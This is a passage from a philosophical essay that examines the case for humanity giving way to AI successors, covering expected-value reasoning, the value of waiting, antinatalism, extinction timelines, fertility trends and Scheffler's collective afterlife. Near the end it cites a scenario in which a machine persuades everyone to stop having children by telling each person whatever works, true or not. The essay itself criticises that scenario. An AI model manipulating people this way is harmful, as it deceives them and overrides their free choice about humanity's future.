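The last row is hard to accept because replacing humanity comes out as the better choice despite a 94% chance that nobody would be left to experience anything. Under the rule, this is acceptable because the good outcome is worth so much, mostly due to the number of successors. If there were only 10 billion of them, the good and bad outcomes would be worth 90 and −90, and the required margin would rise from 5.6 to 55.6 percentage points. Readers who reject the total view for reasons found in population ethics will also reject the low threshold.

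The example also assumes that a unit of suffering exactly cancels a unit of happiness. If suffering counted twice as much, replacement in the first row would have an expected value of −90.

If the table were filled in with published estimates, a decision about the survival of a species would depend on the starting probability assigned to AI consciousness. Using the Digital Consciousness Model's 8% as the chance that successors would be conscious, and assuming that all conscious ones would be happy, replacement would have an expected value of 72 and would seem justified. But the 8% describes chatbots from 2024, and it depends on a starting probability of one in six. Starting at one in a hundred would reduce the expected value to about 4. Shiller and colleagues chose one in six partly because it made the differences between systems easy to see.

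### Why it could pay to wait

The rule's more basic fault is that it compares replacing humanity now with never replacing it, and leaves out the option of finding out more first. This fault would remain even if everyone agreed on the odds.

Suppose the figures in the example are for one generation, and that either humans or their successors could last for 100 generations. With the odds in the first row, replacing humanity at once has an expected value of 90 per generation, or 9,000 in all. Suppose instead that humanity waits one generation, learns for certain whether its successors would be happy, and replaces itself only if they would be. There is a 30% chance that they would, so each later generation has an expected value of 305 (30% of 900 plus 70% of 50). Waiting is then worth about 30,200 in total, more than three times as much as acting at once.

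Waiting is so valuable here because it avoids the bad outcomes and keeps the good one. It would still be the better choice if finding the answer took 84 generations. The answer doesn't have to be certain, either. If a test of whether successors would be happy were right nine times out of ten, each generation after the wait would have an expected value of 258, still far above 90.

All this assumes that replacement is irreversible. If humans could return after a mistake, humanity could try replacement and learn from the result. Even without humans, successors who suffered might correct some mistakes by redesigning themselves, but unconscious successors would have no suffering to alert them that anything was wrong.

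Waiting also carries a risk that humanity will die out from some other cause before it builds any successors. The survey's participants mentioned such a catastrophe far more often than any other barrier to digital minds. In the example, though, acting at once would be better only if the chance of a catastrophe during the one generation of waiting were above 70%.

A more serious difficulty is that we might learn nothing by waiting, in which case we would lose 40 units with each generation of delay, the difference between 90 and 50. Shiller and colleagues are not optimistic that scientists will agree about consciousness within the next several years. *The state of AI consciousness research*, a survey of empirical work, argues more hopefully that researchers can apply the methods of cognitive science to AI systems without first solving the deepest problem about consciousness, and that the results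 can rule out some of the possible answers. The search for a workspace inside language models is research of this kind, and it was impossible before those models existed. A strict agnostic would expect none of this research to settle the matter, and so would have less reason to wait. But someone who believes that no evidence could ever bear on whether machines are conscious would also struggle to defend any particular odds in the table.

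Humanity could postpone its own extinction and still build digital minds. Building them might be the best way to learn about them, but if they suffered, the research itself would be cruel. Caviola and Saad asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad. Opinion was mixed but leaned slightly towards good. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents worried that people would create the first digital minds later, when more was at stake.

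Alexander suggests that making a successor species we could be proud of would take the same kind of work as learning to trust it with decisions about humanity's fate. If so, people who had done that work could ask the successors whether humans should make way for them. The successors would have a stake in the answer, so their advice would be useful only if people had already found another way to check their values.

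## Whether the case supports having no children

A couple could accept that good successors are possible, and that the successors' happiness is a reason to make room for them, and still not know whether to have a child. Shiller concludes that replacing ourselves would be the decent thing for us to do "as a species", but couples decide whether to have children.

### One couple and the whole species

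A group can have an aim without each member having a duty to carry it out. A town may need a fire brigade, for example, without every resident having to join. Shiller allows for small human communities, so his aim is compatible with some people continuing to have children, and it doesn't determine whether a particular couple should be among them.

His argument about resources applies more directly to individuals. One couple's decision not to have children would not noticeably affect whether humanity dies out, but every child uses some land and energy. In the earlier resource example, a human with a welfare of 5 uses resources that could support ten artificial beings with a welfare of 9 each. On the total view, having one fewer child would then add 85 units of welfare, whatever other couples did.

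The gain to artificial successors depends on somebody passing them the resources that a child would have used. Otherwise, the food, housing and electricity stay on the market, where other people can buy them slightly more cheaply, and a couple's childlessness might do nothing for successors. Shiller's thesis includes routing the resources to successors, which would take laws or investment on a large scale. A believer in replacement might therefore achieve more by campaigning for such an arrangement than by remaining childless.

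Shiller wants people to have artificial children, so a couple who made room for successors but declined to raise any would be doing only half of what he proposes.

### Before and after successors exist

The Artificial Replacement Thesis begins with the words "once it is possible". Until replacement is possible, no successor exists who could use the resources a child would take up.

A defender of abstaining now could answer that a child born today will live alongside AI successors. A child born in 2026 may live past 2100, and the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey gave even odds that a computer system would have experiences by 2050. But the child would already exist by then, and Shiller doesn't ask existing people to die early for their successors.

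Her descendants would take up resources too. Benatar calculates in *Better Never to Have Been* that if every couple has three children, an original pair will have 88,572 descendants over ten generations. A birth today could therefore start a line that would still be using land and energy long after AI successors arrived. But as Benatar says, each generation decides whether to continue the line. A descendant deciding in 2080 would probably know far more about artificial minds than her grandparents do now, so they have little reason to make that decision for her by having no children.

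A person also loses more by waiting than humanity does. The species can put off its decision for a generation and learn in the meantime, but a woman who is 30 now and waits until 2050 to have children will be 54. If good successors never came, she would have given up parenthood for nothing. *Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism* argues that if everyone abstained now, there might be nobody to build the successors.

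### How long extinction would take

Abstaining from having children could cause extinction only if enough people did it for long enough. The replacement rate is about 2.1 children per woman, slightly above two mainly because some children die before they can become parents and slightly more boys are born than girls.

The table starts from 8.2 billion people and treats them as one generation. It assumes that a generation lasts thirty years and that birth and death rates never change. The first row uses Torres's estimate of how long the last people would live.

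| Children per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | Time until fewer than one person is left | Further people born |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | About 120 years | None |
| 1.0 | 48% | About 920 years (31 generations) | 7.5 billion |
| 1.575 | 75% | About 2,400 years | 24.6 billion |
| 2.0 | 95% | About 14,000 years | 164 billion |

Stopping all births is much harder to undo than a slow decline. Without frozen embryos or artificial wombs, people could no longer reverse the decision once the youngest women were past childbearing age, about fifty years after the last birth. With one child per woman, nearly 5 million people would remain after 300 years, and they could still decide to have larger families.

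These figures also assume everybody takes part. Suppose 0.1% of people, or 8.2 million, keep having three children per woman while everyone else has none. If their descendants do the same, each generation will be 1.43 times as large as the last, and the population will return to 8.2 billion after about 20 generations, or 580 years. If only one person in a million kept having children at this rate, it would take about 39 generations.

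The recovery depends on children following their parents' example. If 20% of each generation left the community and had no children, the community would take about 52 generations to reach 8.2 billion. If more than 30% left, it would shrink. But voluntary extinction would require almost everyone to agree in every generation until the last. Benatar observes that in a democracy, people committed to not having children could never prevail in the long run against those committed to having them. He doesn't expect humans, under current circumstances, ever to reduce their numbers in order to die out.

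A much smaller human population would be easier to achieve than extinction, and it would free most of the same resources for AI successors. The plan could still work if a few people refused to take part, although their descendants would eventually need some limit on their numbers if the successors were to keep their share of resources.

### Why low fertility is not support

Birth rates are already falling. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. It projects that the population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100.

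The decline may be further along than that. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think humanity is probably below replacement fertility as of 2026, for the first time. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that their paper projects a population peak in 2056. The population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* explains that this happens because the large generations born when fertility was higher are now having children.

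Neither set of figures is evidence that extinction is near. In MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026), the lowest fertility rate among the world's twenty largest economies is 0.76 children per woman. If the whole world dropped to that rate and stayed there, humanity would last roughly another 670 years.

Falling birth rates don't suggest that people want to make way for AI. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, as quoted by Marginal Revolution, find that most of the fall has happened outside rich countries and among women with less money and schooling, who are unlikely to have read about AI successors. They conjecture that the cause is modernity, which makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

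Fertility can fall well below replacement while most people still become parents. Suppose that 20% of women have no children, 20% have one, 50% have two and 10% have three. The average is 1.5 children per woman, yet four in five women are mothers, and this could happen without anyone wanting humanity to end. A replacement antinatalist may welcome such low fertility, but can't assume that the people having fewer children support the view.

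### Care for the last humans

Benatar would like humanity to die out, but he accepts that the last people would probably suffer a great deal. Their hopes for a future beyond themselves would come to nothing. They would also grow old without younger people to produce food, keep order, run hospitals and bury the dead.

He therefore considers a phased extinction, in which a limited number of births continue so that the last generation is smaller. He compares births at about 75% of the replacement rate with an immediate stop. The extra children would make life less bad for many people who already exist, but on his view existing would harm the children themselves.

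If women had one child each for five generations and then stopped, the last generation would number about 200 million instead of 8.2 billion, but there would be about 7.3 billion more births than if everyone stopped having children now. One view Benatar considers recommends minimising total harm. On that view, the plan is better than stopping now only if being in the last generation adds more than about nine-tenths of the harm already in an ordinary life.

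Benatar also considers a view based on rights. We may not take a person's healthy kidney against his will, even if a patient needs it more. Similarly, it may be wrong to create people to ease our own old age, since that treats them as a means to our ends. Benatar doesn't decide between these views, but he says that parents today can't appeal to phased extinction to justify having children, because the problem arises only when a population is shrinking very fast or has become very small.

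Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) objects that he treats the final people as a single group and ignores how much more some of them would suffer than others. A wealthy country could perhaps buy food and care from abroad for decades, while a poor one might lose its only hospital when the last nurses retired.

If robots could farm, nurse and supply electricity, life would be less of a burden for the last people, and a classic antinatalist would have less reason to allow further births. The robots would not need to feel anything to do this work, so Benatar's asymmetry would not count against building them.

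Shiller also expects artificial progeny to keep the last humans company. If these companions are conscious, they will have lives of their own, and billions of old people might need them for decades. This need not be exploitation, since human children often look after their parents willingly. But seventy years after the last birth, every living human would be at least seventy, and the last humans would depend entirely on beings they could no longer control. Shiller's argument relies on these people living in "relative comfort", which would then depend on the successors being kind as well as happy.

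### Scheffler's collective afterlife

Good care might not be enough. In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many of our activities matter to us only because we expect other people to live on after we die. He uses "afterlife" in a non-religious sense, to mean the continuation of human life after one's own death.

Scheffler tests the idea with P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody in this scenario has to die early, yet he thinks people would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. Researchers would have less reason to look for a cure for cancer, and writers would soon lose their readers. People trying to preserve a tradition or help a nation flourish would know they were going to fail. He expects some things, such as relief from severe pain, to matter regardless, and thinks friendship probably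 would too.

Scheffler points out that everyone now alive will die before very long, yet we don't regard this as a catastrophe. If we would regard the infertile world as one, he concludes, then in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

If Scheffler is right, the last humans could lose a great deal through replacement even if they lived long and comfortable lives, but the Future Beneficence Principle requires only comparatively small sacrifices. He considers whether better care would solve the problem, imagining "thoughtfully preprogrammed caregiver robots" for the last generation, but does not find it credible that people would then face the end of humanity calmly.

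He discusses successors, as distinct from caregiver robots, in a footnote that asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons would restore our confidence in what we do. He thinks they might provide "some consolation", depending on what they were like and how their history was connected with ours. But he doubts we would find their survival as good as our own, partly because they might not give us a personal relationship to the future. He compares the future we normally expect to a party we had to leave early, and a future without people we can relate to might seem more like a gathering of strangers.

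Danaher is more hopeful. He defines the collective afterlife as the continued existence of "human-like beings", which need not be human. They should perceive the world much as we do and share our framework of values, but be less vulnerable to disease and decay. He thinks they might sustain meaning in our lives more reliably than biological children, because they would be more likely to survive.

The successors could take over some of our projects better than others. They could prove theorems, read novels and keep a tradition going. If they couldn't get cancer, they would have no use for a cure, so oncology would lose its purpose as the last patients died. Whether a nation could continue through them would depend on whether its last human members accepted them as compatriots. Parents who had raised an artificial child might have the personal relationship to the future that Scheffler thinks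 would be missing.

Danaher's reason also supports having both kinds of offspring. Suppose human descendants have an 80% chance of lasting a thousand years, artificial ones have a 90% chance, and the two chances are independent. There is then a 98% chance that at least one line lasts. Giving up human children would lower that to 90%, making the collective afterlife less secure.

Scheffler's evidence is a thought experiment and a novel, and he admits he is speculating. His infertile world also differs from voluntary replacement, because its people want children and can't have them. The Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of his book, treats the demoralisation he describes as a response to a second catastrophe, separate from one's own death. People who had chosen to be replaced and were proud of their successors might not see their situation as a catastrophe.

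In a slow decline, however, the last humans might not have chosen to be the last. Their great-grandparents could have begun it, leaving a population too small to recover. Scheffler doubts that growing up knowing they were the last generation would help them. He thinks such people might never have had confidence in their activities.

Another objection, which Danaher summarises for IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, compares this view of meaning to a Ponzi scheme because it needs an endless stream of new generations. Humanity will end eventually, so if each generation needed a later one to give its life meaning, the last generation's life would lack meaning, and so would the lives of all earlier generations. A defender of Scheffler could reply that we need a long future, not an endless one. But a replacement antinatalist could then say that AI successors would give the last humans a long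 future, and the dispute would again be about whether those humans could see it as theirs.

### Whether parents are biased

According to Lanier, some people in AI avoid having a baby because it might make them too attached to humanity. Shiller suspects that anyone attached to their own existence has a similar bias. Benatar's explanation for such a bias is that people with pro-natal views are more likely to pass on their genes, so evolution would tend to make us think having children is good whether or not it is.

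Scheffler warns against reading too much into evolutionary explanations. An evolutionary explanation of parental love doesn't show that it isn't really love, just as an evolutionary explanation of eyesight doesn't show that we can't see.

The comparison between eyesight and parental love is only partly convincing. Eyesight helped our ancestors survive by showing them what was there. Loving their children helped too, but it would have done so even if a world of successors were better than a world of humans. Parental love can therefore be genuine and still be weak evidence about which world is better. But the same doubt applies to Shiller's own premises. He relies on our judgements about what makes a life go well, and evolution also gave us our liking for pleasure and dislike of pain.

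Whether parenthood biases a researcher may depend on which of her beliefs it changes. If she had a baby and became more confident that computers can't be conscious, that would be bias, since a baby is no evidence about computers. If she came to care more about the human future, she might have learned something about its value. Similarly, a person who learns Portuguese can discover that poems she couldn't read before are worth keeping, and nobody would tell her to avoid the language so that she could judge them fairly.

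What she learned could still be one-sided, because she has never had the chance to love an artificial child. People who had raised both kinds of child would be better judges, but nobody has done so yet. Childless researchers aren't neutral either, especially if they have spent twenty years building AI and own shares in the company that sells it.

### From persuasion to pressure

Shiller would leave the choice to prospective parents, and Benatar supports a legal right to reproductive freedom "at least for now". People can have a right to do something they shouldn't do, so both can consistently try to persuade people not to have children.

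Governments already try to influence birth rates, usually to raise them. Benatar describes a Japanese plan that included publicly funded parties and boat cruises for single people, and a scheme in Singapore that offered financial incentives for a third child. China's one-child policy aimed to reduce births. A government that wanted humanity to make way for AI successors could use the same kinds of methods.

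Some ways of encouraging people to forgo children leave them as free as before. An argument or free contraception takes no options away, and a grant for raising an artificial child adds one. Taxing human births or withholding benefits from human children makes an existing option worse. A charge of 10,000 a year for each child is 5% of an income of 200,000 but half of an income of 20,000, so it could put parenthood out of reach for the poor while barely affecting the rich. If parents paid and had less to spend on their children, the children would suffer for a decision they didn't make.

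People can also be pressured not to have children when no law or rule forbids having them. If an AI company treated childlessness as a sign of commitment, an employee who wanted both a promotion and a baby would be under pressure. In Torres's scenario, a machine persuades everyone on Earth to stop having children, and it might not need to threaten anyone. But if it told each person whatever would persuade them, true or not, their agreement would not be the free choice Shiller wants to protect. One test is whether they would still agree after learning how the machine had persuaded them.

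A government committed to human extinction could not ignore people who refused to stop having children. If 8.2 million people refused, their descendants could number 8.2 billion, today's population, within about 600 years. If they went on refusing, the government would have to give up its aim or use force, which Shiller rules out. A government that wanted only a smaller human population could leave the same 8.2 million people alone for centuries. If it eventually needed to limit their family size, it could apply a comparable limit to artificial beings.
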